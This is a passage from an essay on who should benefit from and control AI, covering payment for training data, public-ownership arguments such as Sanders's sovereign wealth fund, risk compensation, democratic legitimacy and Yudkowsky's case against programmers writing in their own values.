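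Hutiri and colleagues would keep work out by default and have the system check the owner's conditions each time somebody makes a request. A musician could then allow use in classrooms but forbid it in advertisements. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony, which owns a great deal of music and would benefit from such a system, though that doesn't make them wrong. Asking first has a serious drawback, because most people who wrote old forum posts can't be found. A strict rule would therefore exclude much of the web, even where the writers wouldn't have minded.

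### Publishing and learning

Precel and colleagues argue that developers have broken an implicit social contract. Developers can say that people who publish their work invite strangers to learn from it, and that developers only accepted this invitation. But many people spent years and a lot of money training for a profession when they had no reason to expect that their published work would help to replace them.

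Disappointed expectations alone do not show that people are owed consent or payment. Portrait painters trained for years before photography arrived, and photographers did not owe them compensation. But cameras could be built without the painters' portraits, while developers needed writers' and artists' work to build their models. The argument from expectations is strongest for older material, because anyone who posts a picture openly in 2026 knows that a developer may train on it. Even now, an illustrator who needs to show clients her portfolio may have little choice but to post it.

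Defenders of free training also point out that human artists learn from each other without paying. One reason we allow this is that charging people for learning would mean policing what they remember and how it affects their drawing. Requiring a company to buy a licence for its dataset involves no such intrusion. The company would probably pass on some of the cost to its customers, but textbook publishers already do this when they pay for photographs.

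The comparison with human artists is more convincing when contributors ask for control over style. In early 2025 many people used AI to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Copyright does not generally cover style, so human illustrators may imitate Ghibli too. Banning them from doing so would do a lot of damage to art. If lawmakers banned only machines from imitating a style, they would have to explain why an illustrator may copy it with a pencil but not with software.

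Even if developers' need for data is a good reason to let them use people's work, it may not be a good reason to let them use it for free. Developers may say that they could not have progressed so quickly if they had asked everyone first. Precel and colleagues compare this with the enclosure of English farmland, when poor families lost land rights they had used for generations. Supporters said enclosure allowed better farming methods. Even if they were right, the gains could have been shared with the families who lost out.

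### Rightsholders and everyone else

So far, most of the money has gone to companies that hold rights to other people's work. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the original creators. The other 17 paid intermediaries, such as News Corp, Reddit and the academic publisher Wiley, and gave nothing to the journalists, users and researchers who produced the material. Individual creators usually have too little data for a developer to negotiate with them.

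This is a strong objection to the deals, but it does not show that payment is wrong in principle. A few deals have treated writers better. HarperCollins splits the money equally with its authors, and journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of the newspaper's AI revenue because their unions bargained for it. If a publisher keeps the whole fee, its writers have a complaint against the publisher as well as the developer.

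A larger problem is that many people whose work was used are unlikely to be paid through copyright claims. Even Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books covered only those with a registered copyright. People who post on forums usually keep the copyright in their posts, but they give the site a licence broad enough for it to sell access without asking them. Wikipedia's editors have agreed to let anyone reuse their articles, even commercially, if the user credits them and shares any adapted version on the same terms. A volunteer who spent ten years correcting chemistry articles may have contributed more than a minor novelist, but a court would be much more likely to award the novelist money.

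Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, conclude that copyright and licensing are a poor fit for material that a community maintains together. They suggest that developers should give high-quality data back to the commons, and that people who supply data for a model's later training could own a share of the model. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) stresses that such resources need constant upkeep, while many developers behave as if they could use them for free forever. For Wikipedia, money for servers and staff would probably be more useful than a few cents for each editor. But that money would support the institution, and editors who have since left would receive nothing for their work.

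Some communities want authority over their data more than money. Indigenous groups have developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for data about them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a dataset can be completely open and still violate a community's authority. The people who sing a folk song may have good reasons to keep it out of a commercial model, even if it has no known author and no copyright. It is harder to say who can speak for the singers, especially if they disagree.

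### From refusal to a say over AI

These arguments support payment and, for work that developers have not yet used, often a right to refuse. A few of their defenders also want to use refusal to gain influence over AI. The most developed proposal is *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025). Journalists, researchers, artists and others would pool their data and appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. The representatives could demand money, regular reports, and limits on what a company does with its models. If the company refused, the group would withhold its data.

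Hollywood's actors have already done this on a small scale. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck deals with two AI voice companies that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Those deals cover only an actor's own voice, while *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy* describes something much broader. That broader arrangement would need help from regulators, because competition law may forbid independent sellers from agreeing on common terms.

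Under this proposal, people get influence from having something developers still need. A medical publisher with unpublished trial results could demand a lot, while the plumber from 2009 could demand nothing because developers already have her posts. Developers can also train new models on text that older models produced, which weakens everyone's threat to withhold their work. Even a successful group would be like a steel supplier, which can refuse to sell to arms manufacturers or attach conditions to a sale but doesn't get a vote on its customers' other decisions.

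*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) proposes that contributors' terms, including withdrawal, should apply to the trained model as well as the data. It discusses a creative archive called TRANSFER, whose members can take their work out of the archive but not out of a model trained on it. The proposal would give contributors a continuing right over part of what the developer built, but that right would cover only the use of their own work. For example, a contributor who could withdraw her poems would have no obvious authority over whether the model should help people design viruses.

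In *Democratising AI* (2023), Seger, Ovadya and colleagues accept that sharing profits can acknowledge the human work behind AI, but they do not argue that this work gives people a right to govern it. They think decisions about AI should reflect the preferences of the people it affects. On that view, a novelist with forty books in the training data should have no more say than a farmer who has never written anything, if AI will affect them equally.

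## The case that AI built on shared knowledge belongs to the public

A farmer who has never written anything could still claim a share of AI's profits if developers made their models from something that belongs to everyone. Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, argued this in June 2026 in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. His argument has three premises:

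1. Developers built AI from the collective knowledge of humanity, including books, songs, journalism, computer code and research "spanning generations".
2. This knowledge is a public resource, and a far more valuable one than oil.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.

If all three premises are true, the public should share in the wealth that AI generates. Sanders wants to deliver this share through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets for the public. The fund would receive half the stock of the largest AI companies. But someone could accept all three premises and still think that the share should be 5%, come from taxes, or go to people worldwide.

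The claim about where AI came from is the easiest to accept. Sanders interprets it broadly, and included "every tweet that you send out" when he spoke to reporters later that month, according to Fortune (2026). In the essay he supports it by quoting Sam Altman on the "collective experience, knowledge" and "learnings of humanity" that went into the models. Altman said this in a September 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), after the talk show host Tucker Carlson asked what moral framework OpenAI had put into ChatGPT. Altman answered that the model first learns from all of humanity's perspectives, good and bad, and that the company then trains it to follow rules. So Sanders is right that the head of OpenAI accepts his first premise, but Altman was explaining where a model gets its values, not who should own it. Altman's 2023 remark that AI's benefits belong "to humanity as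 a whole", reported by Fast Company Middle East, would have been better evidence for Sanders's conclusion.

### From land to knowledge

The idea that private owners owe the public something for using a common resource is much older than AI. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. When farmers improved the land, the improvement couldn't be separated from the land itself, so they ended up with both, although Paine thought only the improvement was rightfully theirs. He concluded that every landowner owed the community a "ground-rent". The rent would go into a national fund that paid everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. Rich people would receive the money too, because Paine considered it compensation for a lost inheritance, not charity.

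Paine put the value of the lost inheritance at a tenth of all property and proposed to collect it when owners died. He took an official estimate that England's property was worth £1.3 billion and assumed that about a thirtieth of this, some £43 million, was inherited each year. A tenth of that sum, plus another tenth where the heirs were not the owner's children, would raise about £5.7 million a year. By his figures, this would pay for the grants and pensions and leave around £300,000 for blind and disabled people.

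People make knowledge, unlike land, and Paine has a separate argument for things people make. He says that a man alone on an island can never get rich, and that whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back. This argument fits an AI company much better than the one about land, but it doesn't establish how large a part the company owes. Paine simply applied the same tenth to both kinds of property.

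Herbert Simon, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and one of the founders of AI research, tried to estimate how much income comes from shared knowledge in a 2000 essay for Boston Review. He argued that laziness cannot explain why people in rich countries earn far more than people in poor ones. He attributed the gap mainly to what he called social capital, which is mostly stored knowledge, such as technology and the skills needed to run organisations. He concluded that social capital produces at least about 90% of income in countries like the United States, and that a flat income tax of 90% could therefore be defended on moral grounds. He suggested that 70% would be enough to pay for every government programme and give each inhabitant about $8,000 a year, while leaving earners with roughly three times what he thought they had earned.

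Paine leaves owners the nine-tenths share that Simon gives to society. They differ because Paine was mainly valuing unimproved land, while Simon counted everything people had since learned to do with it. Neither measured these shares, and Simon called his own a rough guess.

In *The Rich Are Hogging Our Common Inheritance*, an extract from their book *Unjust Deserts*, Alperovitz and Daly (2008) looked for better evidence in the economics of growth. Americans produced more than twenty times as much per person in 2008 as in 1800, although they were no cleverer and worked no harder. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow calculated that extra labour and capital explained only about an eighth of the growth in productivity between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed the rest to "technical change in the broadest sense". Alperovitz and Daly conclude that most modern wealth comes from a common inheritance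 of knowledge, and that no individual has a special right to it.

Solow's calculation is good evidence that knowledge matters enormously, but weaker evidence that the knowledge was inherited from earlier generations. His remainder includes everything that extra labour and capital do not explain, such as better schooling, and many of the people who made the discoveries of those forty years were still alive to be paid for them. Alperovitz and Daly also cite an estimate that supports their argument more directly, in which the economist William Baumol credits innovation since 1870 with nearly 90% of current output.

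In an interview with Lardner, in *Unjust Deserts*, Daly proposes testing what Bill Gates deserves for founding Microsoft by asking how far he would have got without the knowledge he inherited. Presumably he would not have got very far. But a harvest needs both a field and a farmer. If we measured the farmer's contribution by what he could grow without a field, we'd conclude that he had contributed nothing, and by the same test the field had contributed nothing either.

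Daly's better argument is that any one inventor is replaceable. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day, and competitors would have written software like Microsoft's if Gates had never been born. The same is plausible for AI, since several companies built similar chatbots at about the same time. This is a good reason to doubt that an inventor who narrowly beats rivals deserves all the rewards, though it doesn't follow that the inventor and rivals together contributed little.

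### What developers have taken

In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) adapts the inheritance argument to training data. He first sets aside artists whose influence on a model is easy to see. Greg Rutkowski, for example, had uploaded many fantasy pictures with detailed descriptions, and early image generators often imitated him. A licensing scheme could pay him without changing who owns the AI companies.

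Furendal thinks that licensing fails for nearly everyone else, because one person's data is worth almost nothing alone and most users accepted a website's terms before they had heard of training data. He proposes treating the data as a digital commons, a resource that people hold together. On this view, companies that turn it into private products are enclosing it, as landowners once enclosed common fields, and they owe compensation to everyone, the farmer as much as the novelist. Furendal compares this to Paine's ground-rent. He also compares it to the view of Philippe Van Parijs, a leading advocate of a universal basic income, that the taxes funding such an income are fees for using what we have all received.

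However, a website is still there after a developer has copied it, unlike a field that a fence closes to the neighbours' cows. Furendal raises this objection himself. A sceptic could say that data is like a river on which AI companies build power stations. The companies own the electricity, but the water still flows for anyone else who wants to build one. The objection also weakens Sanders's comparison with oil. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that oil and gas revenue pays for both funds Sanders holds up as models, Norway's and Alaska's. Norway can sell a barrel of oil only once, so it loses something if a company takes the barrel without paying. Paine's argument also depends on a loss, since he wanted to compensate people whom landowners had dispossessed.

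Furendal replies that the data is still there, but later developers won't have the same opportunity as the first ones, who found an internet full of good, free human writing. Later developers will find more machine-written text, which he feared would make models trained on it deteriorate. They will also find less new journalism, because AI competes with the news sites that pay for it. His fear about machine-written text looks overstated, since models have improved a great deal since he wrote this in 2024, partly through training on other models' output. His concern about the supply of new human writing is better supported. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers had answered each other's questions for free since 2008, now sells AI developers access to its archive. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes standard licences for sharing work freely, also warned in September 2026 that human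 knowledge "is being locked up" in ways that damage research.

That would be a loss to the public, even though website owners are often the ones restricting access. But compensation would depend on the size of the damage, not on the developers' profits. Suppose AI companies cost Wikipedia $50 million a year in server bills and lost donations. They would owe it $50 million a year whether they earned $1 billion or $1 trillion. The enclosure argument is therefore a good argument for paying to maintain the commons, but a weak one for claiming half of the AI industry.

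The comparison with a river helps developers less than it seems to, however. Norway levies a special tax on hydropower even though the turbines leave the water in the river. Good waterfalls are scarce, and a company that has one can earn far more than an ordinary return. A government could tax AI companies for the same reason if only a few could compete and their profits were unusually high. It wouldn't have to show that anyone had lost anything, but it would have to show that the high profits came from something scarce. Text is unlikely to be the source of those profits, because anyone can copy it.

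### Free to all or owned by all

People who say that knowledge belongs to everyone may mean that the public owns it, as the Norwegian state owns Norway's North Sea oil and can turn a driller away or charge for permission. Or they may mean that anyone may use it without asking, as with Pythagoras's theorem or *Hamlet*. A studio that makes a fortune from *Hamlet* owes the public nothing beyond its ordinary taxes. If humanity's knowledge is public in this second sense, Sanders's third premise is false as a general rule, because people regularly get rich from such resources without owing anyone a share.

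In its June 2026 statement *Sharing in the Age of AI*, Creative Commons declared that "ideas and facts belong to everyone", that analysing them by machine is a legitimate extension of human inquiry, and that training can be lawful under copyright. It also called for collective benefit instead of corporate control, and said that those who gain most from the commons must give something back. These positions are compatible, because a resource can be open to everyone while those who benefit most from it are expected to help maintain it.

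By September, Creative Commons had removed the passages about ideas and facts and about lawful training, and had added that the sum of human knowledge "is not an abstract asset merely for AI". It still opposes a simple opt-in or opt-out system, partly because this could block scientific research, so it has not fully moved to treating knowledge as property. It also differs from Sanders on who should be in charge. Creative Commons wants the communities that create and look after the data to set the rules, and most taxpayers do not belong to those communities.

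Sanders could reply that being free to use something is worth little to people who cannot afford to use it. Anyone may train a model on the works of Aristotle, but only someone with a great many chips can make money that way. Van Parijs similarly argues that the chance to invent a new technology is unfairly distributed, so those who get it should pay for it. This is probably the best defence of the claim that the public is owed a share of what companies earn from free knowledge, but it applies just as well to drug companies and car makers.

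### Why AI and not every industry

Watson (2009), in a review of *Unjust Deserts*, objects that the reliance on past generations that Alperovitz and Daly describe is true of every human activity. Philosophers, priests and painters all build on the work of the dead. He also argues that if past society made our wealth possible, then the claim to it belongs to past society, not to the people alive now. In his view, we meet our obligation to the dead by being grateful and by passing on what they gave us.

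The reply to Watson's point about the dead is that they cannot collect a share, so the living have to divide the inheritance somehow. Daly says that no one deserves to benefit from it more than anyone else, because no individual created it. This supports equal shares better than letting the quickest person take everything, although it might also mean that no one has any claim. Developers may also fall short of Watson's own standard. If our duty is to pass knowledge on, a company that keeps what it has learned as a trade secret does not fulfill that duty very well.

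Alperovitz, Daly and Simon would agree that the public's claim extends to every industry that uses inherited knowledge. Simon's tax would fall on all income at the same rate. Alperovitz suggests an annual tax of 2% on the wealth of the richest 5% of American households to pay for education grants. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, holds that AI's benefits belong to everyone because public spending on schools and literacy made AI possible, but that spending also made newspapers and banks possible. If these arguments work, AI companies and hedge funds should both pay because they are rich.

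Furendal writes that models "consume and repeat" the whole of digitised human culture, but he adds that every generation builds on what earlier ones passed on, in AI and in other fields. One could still argue that AI uses this inheritance more directly. A steelmaker relies on centuries of metallurgical knowledge, whereas an AI developer trains the model on the texts that record such knowledge. This difference is real, although dictionaries and search engines also use existing texts directly to some extent.

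Another possible reason for treating AI differently is that it may take the jobs of the people whose culture it absorbed. Furendal points out that welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, and that neither machines nor the workers they replace pay income tax. A land tax might raise the money just as efficiently, but land has no obvious connection with a translator who has lost her job. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues more bluntly that if technology executives are right that their products will destroy a huge number of jobs, they can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair. These are better reasons for singling out AI than the origins of its data. But they would be equally good for a model trained entirely on text its developer had paid for, so they are no longer arguments from inheritance.

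Reason replies that ordinary people already gain from AI without owning it. It cites earlier detection of breast cancer and an 11% rise in the average retirement account over the year to early 2026. The medical example is good because a patient doesn't need shares to benefit from a better scan. The retirement example is less convincing, since many people have little or nothing invested. Alperovitz and Daly reported in 2008 that the poorer half of Americans owned less than 1% of individually held investment assets.

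### Payment or ownership

Furendal concludes that the data commons argument shows only that AI companies owe fair compensation. A government could pay this compensation as a grant or a basic income and leave the companies in private hands. Other supporters of Bernie Sanders's aims agree. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, point out that taxation is the standard way of sharing private rewards with the society that made them possible. Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, accepts that AI was made from the intellectual work of all humanity, but would also rather tax and regulate the companies.

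Paine also faced the opposite complaint, that he did not go far enough. According to Radical Translations, a research project on revolutionary writing, Thomas Spence attacked him for this in 1797 because Spence wanted private property to become common property. Dustin Guastella's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (Jacobin, 2026) takes a similar line, arguing that the public should own AI because the public built it. The inheritance argument instead treats the public as an heir that did not build anything. Guastella's argument is closer to Locke's argument from labour, with the public as the labourer, and has the same weakness, since it supports a claim to only part of the product.

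Furendal does see one advantage in ownership. Many people feel that a tax takes away what is theirs, but few resent a shareholder for collecting a dividend. If citizens held shares, their income would come from their own property, and they would not look like dependants. This might win more support, but it doesn't make the public's claim any larger. His strongest reason for public ownership, which is unrelated to data, is his fear that a few companies could become too powerful for democratic governments to regulate. Some socialists reject the whole discussion of ownership. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, argues that AI is a weapon for cheapening labour, so changing its owner would not help.

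### Stolen or shared

Sanders writes that the technology companies have "essentially" stolen the work of millions of people, but a few paragraphs later he describes the same material as a public resource. These claims seem to conflict, because if a novel is a public resource, a developer who uses it has not stolen from the novelist. If the developer did steal from her, she should get something back, and the public has no more right to the money than the developer has.

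Both claims can be true if they are about different things. The novelist owns her sentences, but nobody owns the English language or the plots of Greek tragedy. Furendal makes this distinction, with licences for identifiable works and compensation to everyone for the rest. A developer would first settle with the people whose property it used, and the public's claim would apply to what was left. Sanders can't claim the same money for both the owners and the public.

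His fund would not make the first of these payments. It would give the novelist exactly what it gave her neighbour, who may have contributed nothing, so it is a very poor remedy for theft. Paine suggests a partial defence. He thought that many employers had grown rich by underpaying their workers, and that nobody could calculate what each worker was owed, so he proposed that society hold the money for them in a common fund. The same reasoning applies to millions of forum posts whose authors nobody can trace, but not to a novel with its author's name on the cover.

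### Humanity and the American people

In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says that AI companies are using the knowledge and labour "of mankind", but he would pay the proceeds to Americans. If the government divided $7 trillion equally among about 340 million Americans, each would hold roughly $20,000, compared with about $850 per person if it included everyone in the world.

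*AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI*, published in Jacobin in July 2026, argues from the left that developers have used creative work from all over the world while the profits go to a handful of American billionaires. It calls Sanders's tax a reasonable way to compensate people, but holds that humanity as a whole deserves control of AI as well as a share of the profits. Furendal similarly worries that, although nationalising the Silicon Valley companies might give Americans more power, most of the world would still have no influence over a technology that is likely to affect its economies too.

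Paine offers the best model for a reply. He thought the earth belonged to the whole human race, yet the full title of his pamphlet proposes "creating in every nation, a national fund". If each country looked after its own people, everyone would be covered. Anthropic's proposal for national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, which Sanders quotes, could work similarly. But every country has land to tax, while very few have a leading AI company. Kenya could set up a fund, but it would have to buy its shares at the market price, while the American fund would receive its shares for free.

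Simon deliberately left justice between nations out of his essay, but he remarked that rich countries can help poor ones quite cheaply by exporting knowledge instead of goods. For AI, this might mean releasing a model's weights so that people in any country could use and adapt it. They would still need computers to run it, and they would receive none of the developer's profits.

Sanders could also say that Congress answers to American voters and can tax only the companies within its reach, so a fund for Americans is better than no fund. That is a sensible defence of the bill, but it does little to defend the argument behind it. Developers also used the work of people abroad, such as a Kenyan programmer's answers on Stack Overflow, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. The argument would therefore give most of the money to foreigners, even though no Congress would pass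 a bill that did so.

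## The case that risk and legitimacy, not authorship, should decide who controls AI

Builders, contributors and heirs all base their claims on where a model came from. Some writers on advanced AI think its origins shouldn't determine who controls it. Imagine a village below a new dam. The villagers didn't design the dam, pour the concrete or supply the water, but most people would give them some say in how high the owner lets the water rise, because they will drown if the dam breaks.

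### Paying people for risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what governments should want if someone were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. They assume, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence could arrive this century. Everyone alive when it arrived would face some danger, possibly including human extinction. Their example is a young girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk whether or not she agreed to it, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a matching share of the benefits if things turn out well.

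They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, which urges policymakers to consider compensating people for a chance of harm, not only for actual harm. Normally, if a lorry demolishes your garden wall, the driver's insurer pays you, but people whose walls the driver narrowly missed get nothing. Bostrom and colleagues think waiting for harm to happen is a bad policy when the victims might be dead or the company unable to pay.

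Even if anyone it harms can sue, a developer bears only part of the risk it creates. Legal liability works reasonably well for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and courts award $1 million for each death. The company could pay for a million deaths, but any further deaths would cost it nothing, and its shareholders can lose only what they invested. Liability therefore gives the company too little reason to guard against the worst disasters.

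Like compensation for damage to the commons, compensation for risk does not grow with the developer's profits. If each person would accept a one in 10,000 chance of death for $100, a developer that exposed 8 billion people to that chance would owe them $800 billion. But the same AI might lead to a malaria vaccine for the girl in Azerbaijan. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging people for the risks they create, without crediting them for the wider benefits, could discourage worthwhile experiments. Anyone calculating the compensation would have to estimate both the risks and the benefits, and nobody can do that with much confidence.

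Some people would refuse the risk at any price, so if a developer needed everyone's consent, a single refusal could stop it. But stopping would also harm some people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who want to live much longer may need superintelligence to arrive soon enough to save them. Since either choice puts some people at risk, it is hard to defend giving every individual a veto. The obvious alternative is a collective decision. This is a reasonable argument for public control, but it goes further than the Risk Compensation Principle, which concerns only payment.

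Neither argument shows that the public owns AI. The villagers can demand inspections, warning sirens and perhaps a lower water level, but the dam and the electricity still belong to someone else. Exposure to risk supports a right to compensation and to control over decisions about the danger, but no broader right to benefits or control.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

In 2017, researchers and others drew up 23 principles for AI at a conference in Asilomar, California. One of them, the shared benefit principle, says that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to it. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, took it as a way of telling whoever eventually gets advanced AI "It's not yours" before anyone knows who that will be.

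Other people Conn interviewed were less comfortable with the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that aiming to benefit as many people as possible could excuse severe harm to a small group. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, thought the principle might promise people only the benefits they could afford. The word "empower" is just as vague, since a company could say it has empowered everyone who buys its chatbot.

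The timing Greene describes matters because it can give even selfish people a reason to share. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people value extra wealth less the more they have, so while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people would gain from something like insurance.

Suppose ten countries have equal chances of winning a race for AI worth 1,000,000 units of wealth. Suppose also that the value of wealth is its base-10 logarithm, so every tenfold increase adds one point. Winning everything is then worth 6 points, and being left with one unit is worth 0. Without an agreement, each country has a 10% chance of everything and a 90% chance of one unit, which is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 points. A guaranteed 1% share is 10,000 units, worth 4 points. Each country should therefore prefer the guaranteed 1%, although the gamble would give it about ten times as much wealth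 on average.

The countries can do better still. Guaranteeing 1% to each of them uses only 10% of the wealth, and they could let the winner keep the rest.

| Agreement | Winner's units (value) | Each loser's units (value) | Expected value before the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 (6) | 1 (0) | 0.6 |
| 1% each, the rest to the winner | 910,000 (5.96) | 10,000 (4) | 4.2 |
| Equal shares | 100,000 (5) | 100,000 (5) | 5 |

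Most of the improvement comes from the small guaranteed minimum, and moving from there to full equality adds much less. Bostrom and colleagues similarly think that in a very rich future, the most important thing is that nobody's share is zero. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, is one way to make such an agreement.

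The example depends heavily on its assumptions. If a country valued every unit equally, perhaps because it wanted to dominate its rivals and not just live well, it would prefer the gamble to a certain 1%. So would a country that thought its chance of winning was above two in three, since 6 × ⅔ = 4. The example also assumes that the losers end up very poor. If each would still have about 6,000 units, say from trade and cheap AI services, the gamble would be worth as much as the certain 1%. The agreement is much easier to reach early, while several contenders still think they might lose. It also needs institutions that can enforce it later, because the winner has to keep its promise when it least needs anyone's goodwill.

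The girl in Azerbaijan has no chance of winning the race, so she has nothing to bargain with. The ten countries could insure each other and leave her out. To include her, we need a stronger thought experiment, John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. That is a respectable argument about fairness, but it won't persuade a government that knows who it is and cares only about its own interests.

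Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument about wealth to power. They think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good reason to guarantee everyone some basic rights, but less clearly a reason to give everyone a vote on what an AI company trains next.

### A say for people affected or ruled

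Democratic theory offers a more direct argument for control. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) examines two of the political scientist Robert Dahl's principles about who should take part in a decision. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. The all-subjected principle is narrower and covers all adults bound by those decisions. Both condemn the exclusion of women from voting before the 20th century, because women had to obey laws they had no part in making, whether or not they had helped to build Parliament.

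In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They propose a "right to AI", under which people affected by AI systems would help set the systems' objectives and decide which risks are acceptable. They compare AI, which already influences who gets a loan or a university place, to infrastructure that a community should manage together. They also argue from the public's role in producing data, but they keep that argument separate from the one about democratic legitimacy, so the legitimacy argument could succeed even if the data argument failed.

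Being affected by a decision is often not enough to earn a vote on it. In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini recalls Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who are deeply affected by a person's choice of whom to marry but have no say in it. Miller points to job applicants, who may have a great deal at stake in an appointment but do not sit on the selection committee. He thinks that affected people can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Valentini similarly argues that their interests often bear on how someone should make a decision, not on who should make it. A developer could accept this and reply that its safety team already considers everybody's interests.

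However, people have a right to choose whom they marry but no comparable right to risk strangers' lives. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) has an example that is much closer to dangerous AI. The US government plans a nuclear test, either over Nevada, where the fallout would kill and injure Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. In a referendum, Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. The vote follows the rules, but the people who will bear the risk have no part in it. I doubt that many Mexicans would feel better if the Americans promised to give their interests due consideration. A vote by an AI company's shareholders would also exclude people who would bear the risk, and if the danger is worldwide, so would a vote in Congress.

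The all-subjected principle addresses a different worry, domination. Miller argues that people who must obey enforceable rules are at risk of it, and that a voice and a vote on those rules give them some protection. On this principle, an ordinary chatbot company owes the public little more than a bakery does, because customers can walk away from either. The public's claim to a say grows as people lose the ability to refuse, for instance when every bank in a country uses the same model to assess loans. That claim would be very strong against anyone who controlled a superintelligence that no government could resist.

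But Miller does not count hypothetical coercion as subjection. The political theorist Robert Goodin points out that states' laws against terrorism and drug trafficking apply to people anywhere in the world, which suggests that the all-subjected principle would give nearly everyone a vote nearly everywhere. Miller replies that such laws do not shape most foreigners' lives. This is sensible for laws that few foreigners will ever break, but it is a dangerous rule for superintelligence, because people who wait until someone rules them to ask for a vote may be too late to get one.

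### Giving the world a say

If the risk is global, these principles seem to require a world electorate, which doesn't exist. *Proximity Principle Adieu* observes that people still react with disbelief to the idea of giving foreigners a say in elections that strongly affect them. It compares this to Britain after the Reform Act of 1832, when middle-class men who had just won the vote were in no hurry to extend it to others.

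Arrhenius replies that the all-affected principle is an ideal for judging institutions, not a voting procedure. Nobody could draw up a new list of voters for every decision, but we can still ask which of two workable arrangements comes closer to the ideal. A treaty between a hundred governments would probably come closer than a decision by one company's board, even if some of the governments represent their people badly.

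Seger and colleagues suggest representative deliberation, in which organisers randomly select people who together match the population, let them question experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Meta has run a nearly global version. In a global assembly of 1,000, each member would represent 8 million people, so Azerbaijan would have one seat, or perhaps two, and the United States about 42. The girl's village would almost certainly have none, but many members would, like her, neither build AI nor own shares in it.

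An assembly like this shows that it is possible to consult the world without a world electorate. But a developer that convenes one chooses the question and can usually ignore the recommendation. Mushkani and colleagues discuss "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part but give them no real power. Assemblies are also slow. Bostrom and colleagues want whoever governs superintelligence to be able to act quickly and to understand the technology, which would be hard for 1,000 strangers. The public could instead set limits in advance and leave specialists to apply them, much as legislatures do with nuclear power.

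It is also unclear that everyone should have an equal say if the right to participate depends on people's interests, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. Equal votes seem about right for a decision that might kill everyone, but translators have much more at stake than dentists in a decision about automating translation.

### Why programmers should not write in their own wishes

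Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea of fairness to the people who make it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines programmers who have solved the technical problems and can give a superintelligence any goal they like. He argues that their work does not earn them the right to choose that goal, because programmers are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

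Yudkowsky asks people to give advice without favouring themselves. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. You may not want that, but you can't tell the programmers to give the world to you instead, because Yudkowsky will delete your name from any advice you offer. You have to recommend a general policy, and few people would recommend letting whoever writes the program decide.

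He then imagines that the programmers belong to al-Qaeda. Most of us would want them not to build their beliefs into the AI, and they would want an atheist American programmer not to do so either. Neither side could persuade the other to consult only its own people, so the advice both could accept is to consult everyone.

Yudkowsky also worries about moral mistakes. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and some of our own practices may horrify our descendants. If programmers gave a superintelligence a short list of moral principles and got one wrong, humanity might never be able to correct it. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* names libertarianism, socialism and making people happy among the ideas that programmers should leave out.

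As an alternative, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in a sense he wants box B. The AI would act where people's improved wishes agreed, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote that he might scrap the plan within a year, but his case against special privileges for programmers does not depend on the plan.

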